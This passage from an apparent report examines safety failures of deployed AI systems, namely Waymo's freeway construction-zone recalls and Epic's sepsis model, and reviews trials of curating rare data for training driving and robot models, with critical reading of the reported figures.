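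According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard. Waymo's update was meant to improve recognition, give construction zones a higher priority, and slow the car when it might be in one. The company resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

The entries in the November filing start on 1 October, and Rivers reports eight entries between then and 6 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes coned off for construction, according to passages of the filing quoted in *Waymo Is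 Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

The November recall covers the failure that the June recall was meant to fix. In May, cars drove past cones into freeway lanes closed for construction, and in November they did so again with the June update installed. The November recall is also broader because it applies to closed freeway lanes in general and includes Waymo's sixth-generation system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth.

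The filings don't show that the software failed for the same reason each time. A car that fails to recognise a row of cones can end up in the same closed lane as a car that recognises them but steers away from something else. The filings also give no reason why the listed entries start about three months after freeway driving resumed. The update may have worked until a new kind of closure or a later release brought the problem back, or it may have failed at a low rate all along. The filings can't show which, because they don't include the number of closures the cars handled correctly.

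California's Department of Motor Vehicles judged the repairs inadequate and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. It said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also cited a Waymo's attempt to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, which affected five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

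### How much harm the recalled failures caused

These failures have contributed very little to Waymo's measured harm. The two freeway recalls list 24 entries with no reported collision, the school-bus filing reports none either, and the hand-signal recall followed a single crash. Waymo's cars had about 155 injury crashes through March 2026, so almost all recorded injuries must have come from other situations. In January, for example, a Waymo in Santa Monica struck a child near an elementary school, where every city driver should expect children. Two federal agencies are investigating the crash.

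Waymo's record so far does not support the claim that rare situations cause most of the harm, but it does include reproducible failures that its good average hides. When seven cars entered closed lanes on one day, the incidents were closer to one repeated mistake than to seven unrelated ones, because the cars share their software.

These errors may have caused little harm partly because most of the cars broke a traffic rule but could still avoid people. Waymo says in its school-bus filing that the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working as its cars drove past. A car that wrongly enters a closed lane may still brake for a worker standing in it. We don't know how reliably it would do so at freeway speed, and 24 entries without a collision do not rule out a substantial risk. If one entry in eight had seriously injured a worker, the 24 entries would have caused three serious crashes, as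 many as Waymo's cars had from all causes in their first 220 million miles.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known hospital case is almost the opposite, because the condition was common and the model did poorly on average for years before outsiders measured its performance. The condition was sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a model from Epic, a company that supplies electronic records to many US hospitals. The model calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from those records and could alert staff when the risk was high.

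In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. The model ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic's documents had reported 76% to 83%.

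At the alert level the researchers studied, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those patients, about one in eight, had sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 patients who had it. Many of its correct alerts also added little, because only 183 went to patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic objected that the study left out the adjustments a hospital should make before using the model. The two sides also defined the onset of sepsis differently, which can change the number of cases and how early an alert appears to be. Neither objection helps a hospital that switched the model on without checking it against its own patients.

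Part of the problem was that the model used doctors' orders for antibiotics as a shortcut. These orders are a good sign of sepsis because doctors place them when they already suspect an infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues found that the model ranked patients about as well as chance when they used only predictions made before doctors had begun to act.

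Epic revised the model in 2022. Ross reported in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that the new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of onset. Epic also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it. Local training addresses differences between hospitals, but a hospital that later changes its practice will have to check the model again.

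### Why hospitals learn of failures more slowly

Waymo identified the first school-bus incident through its own monitoring on 22 September 2025 and began installing a fix 44 days later. The Michigan study covered hospital stays that ended by October 2019 and was published 20 months later. Epic's revision came more than a year after the study.

A missed case of sepsis is hard to recognise. A recording of a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus shows the error at once, but when a patient with sepsis deteriorates, someone has to review the chart to decide when the sepsis began and whether an earlier alert would have helped. The records will also show a false alarm if an alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient recovers before meeting the definition of sepsis.

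Responsibility is also more divided in hospitals. Waymo writes the software, owns the cars and receives their recordings, and its automated systems search millions of miles of driving each week for bad behaviour. Epic wrote the sepsis model, but the hospitals treated the patients and held the outcome records. No rule like NHTSA's crash-reporting order required hospitals to report sepsis cases that the software had missed, so one hospital could find a fault without the others hearing of it.

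Hospitals had enough cases to learn from. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, about 5,100 hospital stays, which a large hospital can have in a few months, would include 340 cases. That is enough to estimate the share of cases the model catches to within about five percentage points. The hospital also needs someone to define sepsis, review the records and compare them with the alerts.

Waymo has the opposite problem with freeway closures. It learned within days that its cars had first entered closed sections, but seven months and several changes later it still had no final fix.

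## Curating rare driving data: what the trials found

A company that finds a fault, such as the one that sent Waymo's cars into closed freeway lanes, can keep its cars off the roads where the fault appears, add a rule to the software, or change the data from which the software learns. Driving companies routinely change the data through a process called the data engine, and researchers have tested several ways of carrying out its steps.

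### The data engine, step by step

Suppose a car fails to see that a row of cones closes its lane. The engine deals with the fault in seven steps:

1. The fleet drives with the current model and records its sensor data.
2. Software or staff search the recordings for signs of failure, such as hard braking or a call for remote help.
3. A search of older recordings retrieves similar scenes, because one row of cones is too little to learn from.
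4. People mark the cones and the closed lane in each scene, or check the marks of a slower, more accurate model.
5. Engineers retrain the driving model on the old data and the new scenes.
6. They test it on other cone scenes, and on ordinary driving in case something else has got worse.
7. The company sends the new model to the fleet, and the cycle starts again.

*Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes one such cycle at Nexar, a dashcam company whose software warns of approaching collisions. Nexar trained the first version on about 40,000 labelled videos, and it did poorly on animals, intersections at night and bad weather. The company then ran that version on millions of unlabelled drives and sent the clips that the software scored as risky to professional annotators. Nexar also searched an index of its recordings for neglected categories such as snow and animal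 crossings. When the annotators found a high-scoring clip harmless, the company added it to the training data as an example of a false alarm.

The second version trained on 178,500 videos. In a test on rare situations, it warned of 78.9% of animal incidents in advance, up from 66.1%, and false alarms in that category fell from 7.4% to 3.7%. Animals remained the hardest of the ten categories.

The search found surprisingly few new positive examples (mainly collisions). Their number rose from 20,000 to 24,100 between the two versions, while the number of negative examples rose from 20,000 to 119,500. Another 34,900 videos showed hard braking. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the added negative examples. The choice of videos also can't explain all of the improvement, because the training set more than quadrupled and the training procedure changed.

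Searching by risk score can also miss dangers. If the first version confidently classifies a deer at the roadside as harmless, the deer gets a low score and no annotator sees it. Searching the index for "animal" avoids this problem, but only for dangers that someone has thought of.

### Finding rare objects to label

To test whether the choice of data matters, researchers have to hold the amount fixed. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues did this at Waymo in 2022, in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*. They trained a vehicle detector on a fully labelled tenth of a public dataset and treated the rest as unlabelled. They then asked which vehicles people should label next if they could label only about 3% of the remaining ones.

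Their method looks for vehicles unlike the others. The detector turns each vehicle into a list of numbers, its features. Ordinary cars have similar features and crowd together, while a flatbed trailer lies in a sparse region. A second model, called a normalizing flow, learns how dense each region is. It does so by learning a reversible transformation from the features x to new numbers z that follow a bell-shaped distribution, whose density is easy to calculate. The density of the original features is then

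log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|.

The last term corrects for stretching. In one dimension, if the transformation doubles every distance, vehicles are twice as densely packed in x as in z. A vehicle's rareness score is −log p(x), so it is high where vehicles are sparse.

The researchers used each of several methods to pick 1,268 vehicles, gave the detector their true labels, and had a model label the rest. They used vehicles longer than 7 metres, which make up less than 4% of the total, as a stand-in for rare ones. Average precision, the measure in the table, is high when a detector finds most of the vehicles and raises few false alarms.

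| Way of choosing vehicles to label | Large vehicles among those chosen | Average precision, large vehicles | Average precision, regular vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 2.6% | 35.5% | 88.1% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% | 35.3% | 87.9% |
| Disagreement, leaving out poorly visible vehicles | 24.6% | 47.8% | 89.3% |
| Rareness score | 30.6% | 48.3% | 88.8% |

With the same number of human labels, selecting data by rareness instead of at random raised average precision on large vehicles by almost 13 points without lowering it on regular ones. The 30.97% gain in Jiang and colleagues' abstract comes from a different comparison, in which a stronger model filled in the missing labels. That figure is relative to the starting value: average precision on large vehicles rose 13.5 percentage points, from 43.6% to 57.1%. A detector trained with all the human labels reached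 60.2%.

Choosing data by how much detectors disagreed was no better than choosing at random, even though it picked out five times as many large vehicles. Jiang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing rare objects from hard ones. When a parked van hides most of a car, the detectors disagree because there is too little to see, and more examples of hidden cars don't help much. When the researchers left out vehicles that were at least 50 metres away or had returned few laser points, choosing by disagreement worked almost as well as choosing by the rareness score.

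Buses are only mildly rare, and the test measured detection in recordings, not driving. Engineers who already know which kind of object they want can do better by searching for it directly. When the researchers used the true labels to select large vehicles, average precision on those vehicles reached 58.3%, but on regular vehicles it was slightly lower than with random selection. The rareness score is most useful when nobody has yet identified the kind of object the detector misses.

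### Weighting the difficult moments

A developer can also keep the dataset the same and change how often training uses each part of it. *Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) compared six ways of doing this on more than 100,000 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo. The driving models used *offline reinforcement learning*, which means they learned from recordings which actions lead to good results and did not drive during training. The reward favoured progress, safe distances, smooth driving and stopping at red lights.

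The six schemes came from three ideas about which moments matter. One used hand-written signs of difficulty, such as sudden braking or two vehicles on converging paths. Another gave more weight to moments when the human driver did something unusual. The third was to train several simple models and see where they disagreed. Guillen-Perez applied each idea both to single moments and to whole scenes.

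To measure disagreement, Guillen-Perez trained five "scout" models to imitate the human driver, each on a different four-fifths of the data. At every recorded moment, each scout predicts an acceleration and a turning rate. The score is

disagreement = variance of the five accelerations + variance of the five turning rates.

Suppose the scouts approach a merging lorry and predict accelerations of −4, −3, 0, 1 and 1 metres per second squared, with identical turning rates. The mean is −1 and the variance is 4.4. On an empty road they might predict −0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, with a variance of 0.004. Training samples the moment with the lorry far more often than the one on the empty road. A whole scene's score is the 99th percentile of its moments' scores, so a single confusing second can make the scene count as difficult.

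Guillen-Perez tested the finished models in a *closed-loop* simulator, where the car's actions change what happens next. The table shows the share of test scenes in which the car collided.

| Basis of the weights | Weighting single moments | Weighting whole scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written signs of difficulty | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Disagreement among scouts | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| Rarity of the driver's action | 6.5% | 9.0% |

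Without weighting, the rate was 16.0%, which Guillen-Perez compares with 5.5%. A second unweighted model, trained partly by imitating human drivers, had a rate of 14.0%. It is the fairer baseline because the weighted models' training also included imitation.

Guillen-Perez gives the number of test scenes as 1,000, but all 32 rates for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and reaching the goal are multiples of 0.5%. With 1,000 scenes, about four in five of them should not have been. The figures fit a test of 200 scenes much better. If there were 200, the best model would have collided 11 times and the fairer baseline 28 times. A difference that large is unlikely to be luck, though the true reduction in the collision rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 percentage points. Weighting by the rarity of the driver's action would have led to 13 collisions, too close to 11 to show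 which method is better.

One likely reason disagreement worked here but failed for Waymo's detector is that these models received the positions and speeds of other road users as numbers, so a half-hidden car could not confuse them in the same way. The scouts would then have disagreed mostly about what to do, and more practice can settle such disagreements.

Even the best of these models collided in about one scene in 18. Scenes in this dataset last nine seconds, according to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The scenes were difficult, but a car that crashes this often has many easy mistakes left to correct. The trial can't show how much the same weighting would help a robotaxi that already drives well.

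### Looking for the worst scenario

Mobileye's tool, Meteor, uses an AI agent to choose training data. It implements Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's proposal to focus training on whichever named scenario has the highest average loss.

Suppose a model's average loss is 2 over a hundred variations of a scenario with a fallen motorcyclist. Another scenario has 99 pictures with a loss of 0.1 each and one mislabelled picture with a loss of 50, so its average loss is about 0.6. Training that prioritises the scenario with the highest average loss would concentrate on the motorcyclist, whereas a method that focused on the single picture with the highest loss would train the model on the wrong label.

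Training alternates with Meteor. The agent looks at the model's failures and guesses at a cause. In one example, it suggests that the model overlooks pedestrians whose head, torso and legs aren't all visible at once. It then writes searches, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", and runs them on an index of millions of hours of driving. Another AI model has already written a description of each clip in the index and scored it for visibility, rarity and complexity. If the driving model does significantly worse on the retrieved scenes than on average, the agent accepts its guess and sends those scenes to training. When the recordings contain too few examples, it generates more.

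This procedure goes further than a rareness score because it checks whether the model fails. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat a failure as reproducible if the agent can name it in words, but a slightly misaligned camera could cause repeated errors that no description of the scene would capture. Their May 2026 account of Meteor contains no measurements of how much Meteor improves a driving model, so the case for it rests on their argument and on how well its parts have worked elsewhere.

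### Simulating dangerous traffic

In a simulator, engineers can create dangerous encounters instead of searching for them. University of Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* describes how Feng, Liu and colleagues did this in 2023 with a method called dense reinforcement learning. They trained the vehicles around the self-driving car, not the car itself. The training data left out long stretches of ordinary driving and kept the moments that required a reaction, such as another driver running a red light. After training, the vehicles created such moments often. In the tests, a real car drove on a closed track and reacted to virtual traffic.

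A car will obviously crash more often among terrible drivers than in ordinary traffic, so the raw count of crashes is misleading. The standard correction is *importance sampling*, which counts each crash according to how likely its circumstances would be on a real road:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × sum over crashes of (natural probability ÷ simulated probability),

where n is the number of simulated encounters.

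For example, suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 real encounters, and the car crashes in a fifth of these cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is 2 per million encounters. If a simulator makes one encounter in ten a cut-in, 1,000 encounters will produce about 100 cut-ins and 20 crashes. Each crash counts as 1/10,000 because cut-ins are 10,000 times as common in the simulator as in reality. The estimated crash rate is 20 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 1,000, again 2 per million. Seeing 20 crashes in natural traffic would take about 10 million encounters.

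The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, under two conditions. The simulator must be able to produce every kind of crash that can really happen, because weighting cannot account for crashes that are never simulated, such as one involving a fallen motorcyclist. The natural probabilities must also be right. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as the engineers believe, the estimated crash rate from cut-ins will be a tenth of the true rate.

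An encounter usually involves many decisions, and its weight is the product of their ratios. If a hundred decisions each have a ratio of 0.9, the product is about 1/38,000, while a hundred ratios of 1.1 give almost 14,000. When weights vary this much, a few encounters can dominate the result. Changing the traffic only at dangerous moments avoids most of this problem, because the ratio is exactly one at all other moments.

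The same correction can apply to training. If a developer shows the model an example 100 times as often as it occurs and divides its effect on the model by 100, the adjustments to the model are the same on average as in ordinary training, but less noisy. Guillen-Perez describes no such correction. The weighted models in that study learned from a larger share of difficult cases than real driving contains, which could have made them timid, although in the test they travelled further along their routes than either unweighted model.

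University of Michigan Engineering reports a 99.99% reduction in test miles, or a factor of 10,000, but the headline of the same article gives a factor of 1,000. Both figures apply only to testing, and a company still has to repair the faults it finds.

The group's later study, from 2026, is about that repair. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, engineers who train a car on its crashes face a "seesaw problem", in which fixing one fault brings out another. The researchers instead trained on both crashes and near misses, as Liu and Feng had recommended in their preprint. Near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated tests.

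The university reports a 90% improvement in safety performance at its test track, and in one place "up to 90%", but does not state which measure improved or what the comparison was. If crashes fell by 90% compared with a car trained on crashes alone, near misses would be very valuable training data. But the improvement could mostly reflect the benefit of more training of any kind if the comparison was with the car before any extra training.

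### Generating the missing camera views

Dashcams record many strange events, but most film only the view ahead, and a self-driving model may require images from several cameras. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, try to make such footage usable. Their system estimates how the filming car moved, then generates video of the side and rear views, inventing whatever the front camera never showed.

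The researchers tested the result on Alpamayo R1, a driving model that takes four camera views. The front view was real, the telephoto view was a crop of it, and the system generated the two side views. For part of the data, real side views also existed, so the researchers could compare training on real views with training on generated ones. They then ran the trained models in a closed-loop simulator built from recordings of unusual situations, such as work zones and complex intersections.

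| Extra training for Alpamayo R1 | Collision rate | Driving score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.8% | 0.534 |
| 10,000 random drives | 11.1% | 0.716 |
| Random drives and rare NVIDIA clips, real side views | 0% | 0.764 |
| Random drives and rare NVIDIA clips, generated side views | 0% | 0.748 |
| The same with rare Waymo clips added, generated side views | 5.6% | 0.748 |

Most of the drop in collisions came from the random drives, which were not selected for rare events. The rare clips account for the last 11.1 points, which represent very few crashes. Liu and colleagues mention 53 test events with two runs of each, but none of the nonzero collision rates is possible with 53 events or 106 runs. The rates fit about 18 results each: 10 collisions in 17, then 2 in 18, 0 in 18 and 1 in 18.

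If so, the whole advantage of the rare clips is two fewer collisions. If the two models were equally safe and had two collisions between them, both would fall to the model without rare clips about a quarter of the time. A record of no collisions in 18 is also consistent with a true rate as high as 15%, which is above the 11.1% recorded without rare clips. The difference between 10 collisions in 17 and 2 in 18 is large enough to show that extra training helped a great deal, but the test is too small to show that rare clips reduced collisions further. The models with rare clips also had more training data in total, so even a clear gain would not prove that rarity was the reason.

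The driving scores are more informative than the collisions because they change even without a crash. They suggest that generated side views are nearly as useful as real ones, and they show that a rare clip from one source can't always replace one from another. With generated views, adding the Waymo clips raised the score for unusual vehicles from 0.717 to 0.765 but lowered the score for complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699. This may be because, as the researchers found, the NVIDIA collection had 62 intersections where a worker or police officer was directing traffic, while the Waymo collection had none.

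### Compared with simply adding data

A company can collect more of everything instead of choosing its data. Whether that works depends on how the company measures success. An *open-loop* test gives the model a recorded scene and measures how far its planned path is from the one the human driver took. The model's plan doesn't affect the next scene, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes.

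In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zheng, Yang and colleagues trained models on up to 4 million examples, about 30,000 hours of driving. Doubling the data cut the open-loop error by about 12% (a power-law exponent of 0.188). In closed-loop tests, the safety score rose quickly up to a few hundred thousand examples, then more slowly.

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained models on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving data. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the open-loop error by less than 3%. They estimated that a further 5% reduction would take another 273,000 hours, and their estimates had tended to be optimistic. A larger model needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller model's performance at 8,192.

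Naumann and colleagues' closed-loop results stopped improving much earlier. In two simulated highway scenes with little traffic, the cars drove about a kilometre before leaving the road, whether the model had trained on 256 hours of driving or far more. The researchers blame this partly on the recordings, which contain few examples of steering back from the edge of the road because human drivers seldom drift towards it. Once the model has drifted a little, it is in a situation that is rare in its training data, and its next error is likely to be larger. Thousands more hours of good driving add few examples of steering back, so the researchers suggest generating some and adding them to the training data.

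By contrast, a larger study by Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, found that closed-loop failures kept falling as the researchers used more computation for training. They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. They counted a simulated run as a failure if the car collided, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

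These results are less contradictory than they look. Baniodeh and colleagues increased the size of the model together with the data, whereas the other two studies mainly varied the data. Baniodeh's models also received a list of road users and their positions instead of camera images, so flaws in simulated images could not affect them. The team had already curated the data to some extent by removing duplicates and filtering the recordings for interest and variety. Their study therefore shows that training on a larger scale can keep improving closed-loop driving, but not that unselected data would have done as well.

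Zheng and colleagues made the most direct comparison between choosing training examples and collecting more of them. They kept the total at 2 million examples and increased the share of two situations that their model handled badly. One was joining a highway from a side road. Raising the number of such examples from 643 to 2,569 cut the open-loop error in that situation by about a quarter. According to the overall scaling curve, a similar cut in average error takes four times as much data of every kind, which would mean 6 million more examples instead of about 1,900. The ratio is only a rough guide because the curve describes average error, but choosing examples is far more efficient if the company knows what to look for.

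Developers may not need to collect examples of some combinations. Zheng and colleagues removed every example of steering around an obstacle at highway speed from the training data. A model trained on 50,000 other examples did badly on that manoeuvre, but one trained on 2 million did better on it than on similar manoeuvres that it had trained on, presumably because it had learned about high speeds and obstacles separately. As with the digits in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the data must include the parts even if it doesn't include the combination. Zheng and colleagues ran this test and the highway-joining test only in open loop, and the larger open-loop gains from more data had not fully carried over to closed-loop driving.

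Jeon, Kim and colleagues studied how larger datasets changed the internal workings of driving models. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict where another vehicle would be in one to four seconds from a model's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, those numbers contain that information in usable form. With more data, models became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but they still registered the dangerous vehicle too late before near-collisions. When the researchers corrected the internal prediction, the planned path often became safer. The models also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles from the scene, which should have made driving easier. They evidently used surrounding traffic as a shortcut, and more data from the same traffic would contain that shortcut too.

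### Evidence from real roads

None of these trials compared crashes on public roads with and without curated data. Waymo's researchers measured rare-object detection in recordings, the tests of weighting and generated views took place in simulators, and the Michigan group used real cars on closed tracks. Waymo's low crash rate is consistent with a good data engine, but better sensors, detailed maps and a careful choice of roads could also explain much of it. Waymo's recalls show that a car can repeat a failure after an update meant to prevent it.

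A company could run a road trial by installing the retrained model in a random half of its fleet and leaving the old one in the rest. Waymo's cars have had about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, so reliably detecting a 20% reduction would take roughly 500 million miles with each version, more than the fleet has driven in its history. The trial could detect changes in specific failures with far less driving. If the old model wrongly passes 5% of stopped school buses and the new one passes 1%, about 280 encounters with each version would usually be enough to show the difference. A company that already searches its recordings for such encounters could count and publish the successes as well as the failures.

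## Do the same curation methods work outside driving?

Driving researchers have shown that a detector can learn more from a fixed number of labels if those labels go to unusual vehicles instead of randomly chosen ones. A robot maker or a hospital has different data and errors, so it can't assume that the same selection method will help. It needs to test the method on its own kind of data and rule out simpler explanations for any improvement.

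### What would count as transfer

A convincing trial would meet four conditions:

- It uses the same method as the first field, or a close adaptation.
- It gives the competing models the same amount of data or computation, because extra data of almost any kind can help.
- It compares the chosen data with a random sample.
- It reports results on rare or unfamiliar cases, not only on average.

An algorithm can move from one field to another. For example, a hospital could use Waymo's rareness score to choose tissue slides for labelling. Data and trained models can move too. Stulp and colleagues cite several experiments confirming that robot models benefit from earlier training on web images and text. Working practices can also move, such as recording every failure and searching old logs for similar cases, but they are the hardest to test because they have no fixed procedure. Evidence for one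 kind of transfer provides little support for another, so a hospital has no reason to trust the rareness score just because robot models benefit from web images.

None of the trials below both uses a method that began in driving and meets all four conditions. The nearest candidate is one component of a robot-training system, and nobody measured its effect separately. Several trials come close to meeting the conditions, but their methods came from research on language and images.

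### Weighting whole robot datasets

Robot recordings come from many laboratories with different arms, cameras and tasks. The largest public collection, Open X-Embodiment, combines more than 60 datasets containing over two million demonstrations. Developers have usually relied on judgement to decide how much of each dataset to use.

Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, replaced that judgement with a method adapted from DoReMi, which sets the proportions of different kinds of text in a language model's training data. It has three steps:

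1. Train a reference model on all the data in their natural proportions.
2. Train a second model while adjusting the share of each dataset. A dataset gains weight when the second model's error on it exceeds the reference model's error.
3. Average the shares over the whole run and use them to train the final robot model.

In symbols, the second step looks for

min over θ, max over α, of Σ αᵢ [Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(reference)],

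where θ stands for the second model's adjustable numbers, αᵢ is the share of dataset i, and Lᵢ is the loss on it. The difference in brackets is the *excess loss*.

*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) gives an example of why it matters to subtract the reference model's loss. Suppose the demonstrations in dataset A are so erratic that no model can get its loss below 0.90, and both models have already reached that level. On dataset B, the reference model has a loss of 0.50 and the second model 0.60, and 0.20 is achievable. A rule that favours the highest loss puts all the weight on A, where neither model can improve. A rule that favours the highest excess loss puts the weight on B, because the excess is 0 on A and 0.10 on B.

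The method had to be adapted from text to robots because robot arms move at different speeds and over different distances, and larger movements produce larger losses. In one test, Hejna and colleagues replaced the movements in part of a dataset with random numbers. The procedure gave the random movements 94% of the weight when they were larger than the real ones, and 16% when both had the same scale.

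The researchers trained the final models on 11 datasets and tested them on objects, starting positions and movements that differed from the training data. Weights from *Re-Mix* beat natural proportions by 38% and experts' weights by 32%, though it is unclear from the paper whether these are percentage points or relative gains. When the researchers cut the data to a quarter, the success rate was 82.5% with *Re-Mix*, 52.5% with the experts' weights and 37.5% with natural proportions. Each figure appears to come from 40 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain *Re-Mix*'s lead.

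On Bridge, another robot dataset, the weights made no noticeable difference when the model trained on all the data. They helped only after Hejna and colleagues cut the dataset to a quarter of its size. The researchers suggest that a model trained on the full dataset could already fit every scene well.

Sima and colleagues reduced the compute needed for the search by finding the weights with a small model, then used those weights to train larger models. They tested seven groups of tasks on real robots. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages.

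| How training divides the data | Average success | Stacking cups (4% of the data) | Inserting pegs (7%) | Two largest groups, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to size | 64.1% | 62.4% | 47.2% | 74.7% |
| Equal shares | 68.4% | 65.8% | 51.4% | 80.5% |
| *Re-Mix* weights | 74.8% | 72.5% | 65.4% | 80.2% |
| *ProMix* weights | 76.2% | 76.1% | 72.3% | 74.9% |

Sampling in proportion to size is the same as sampling at random, so the fairest measure of the benefit is the 12-point gain over proportional sampling, not the 8-point gain over equal shares that Sima and colleagues emphasise. The last column shows a loss that isn't visible in the averages. Compared with equal shares, *ProMix* improved the smaller groups but did about 6 points worse on the two largest, wiping tables and handling mugs. *Re-Mix* improved the smaller groups without that loss. Sima and colleagues treat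 the two methods as equally good on average because the difference between them is within the margin of error.

They also removed the reference model, so that the weight went to whichever group had the highest loss. Success in the worst group fell from 68.5% to 54.2%, even though this version had 50% more steps to search for weights. In driving, Mobileye's proposal to concentrate on the named scenario with the highest average loss could have the same problem, since some scenarios have a high loss only because a driver has two equally good options.

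### Scoring single demonstrations

Weighting a whole dataset can't separate its good demonstrations from its bad ones. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) scores each demonstration separately, using datamodels, a technique originally developed for images and language.

The scores estimate how much each demonstration would help with one particular task. In the simplest version, the researchers train thousands of small models, each on a different random tenth of the data, and measure every model's error on a few demonstrations of the target task. They then fit the formula

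predicted performance = sum of the scores of the demonstrations used in training.

A demonstration gets a positive score if the models that happened to train on it tended to do better. Training thousands of large models would cost too much, so for these the researchers calculate how the final error would change if a demonstration had slightly more weight in training.

For the tests on real robots, the researchers selected 0.5% to 1% of a large public collection and combined it with 10 to 40 demonstrations of the new task. None of the new tasks appeared in the collection. The comparison model received a random sample of the same size.

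| Task | Attempts | New demonstrations only | With random data added | With chosen data added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball | 14 | 21.4% | 35.7% | 50.0% |
| Pouch | 17 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 70.6% |
| Sink, on a robot absent from the collection | 39 | 33.3% | 43.6% | 64.1% |
| Three household tasks together | 32 | 9.4% | 26.6% | 59.4% |
| Average | | 20.4% | 30.9% | 61.0% |

This is among the clearest results for data selection outside driving, although the researchers trained only one model for each entry, so part of each difference could be random variation between training runs. Choosing the demonstrations that looked most like the new task worked much less well, and the best such method averaged 40.0%. Dass and colleagues found that the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring demonstrations often looked alike, which suggests that the useful ones differed in how the robot moved.

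The advantage was smaller in simulation. On ten long tasks, models trained on the chosen data succeeded 37.8% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the best similarity method and 27.7% for models trained on all the data. In a follow-up on five of those tasks, most of the advantage over similarity methods disappeared when the researchers kept at least a fifth of the data.

Dass and colleagues warn that adding data without care can harm a robot model. In their experiments, it more often limited the improvement than did harm. Adding randomly chosen data raised average success on the real robots by about 10 points, and adding all the data helped in nine of the ten simulated tasks. The worst case was a simulated collection in which poor attempts outnumbered expert ones by about three to one. On one task in that collection, a model trained on a selected tenth of the data succeeded seven times as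 often as a model trained on all of it.

Scoring the demonstrations takes three to five times as long as training a robot model, so the comparison matches the amount of data but not the amount of computation. Extra computation probably would not have helped the alternative. When Dass and colleagues trained the model on all the data for four times as long, its success rate fell from 43% to 38%.

### Learning from a robot's own mistakes

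Both of those methods choose from existing recordings. The robotics company Physical Intelligence produces new recordings by letting robots try a task and fail, a method called Recap (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*). This is much closer to how driving companies use their fleets.

A robot first learns from human demonstrations, then attempts the task repeatedly. People record whether each attempt succeeded, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second model, the *value function*, learns to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain until success. Comparing its estimates before and after an action shows whether the action helped:

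advantage = steps expected before − steps expected afterwards − steps taken.

Suppose a robot folding a shirt has 100 steps to go. If 30 remain after it has taken 50, the advantage is 100 − 30 − 50 = 20, so it is 20 steps ahead. If it drops the shirt and 120 remain after the same 50 steps, the advantage is 100 − 120 − 50 = −70.

Recap keeps both recordings. It labels actions above a threshold "positive" and the others "negative", treats every human correction as positive, and trains the robot model on all the actions with their labels. In use, the model receives the label "positive" and produces actions like those that had that label in training. On a shirt-folding task, this worked better than a method that used the same recordings but gave bad actions little weight.

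On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, training on the new recordings roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. Amin and colleagues also targeted one specific fault by laying a shirt on the table in a position that often led the robot to fold it wrongly, for instance with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

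These trials did not control for the amount of data. The improved models had trained on hundreds more attempts per task than the earlier ones. Another 600 ordinary demonstrations might have helped as much, or less, because skilled people seldom make the robot's mistakes. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain came from recording failures.

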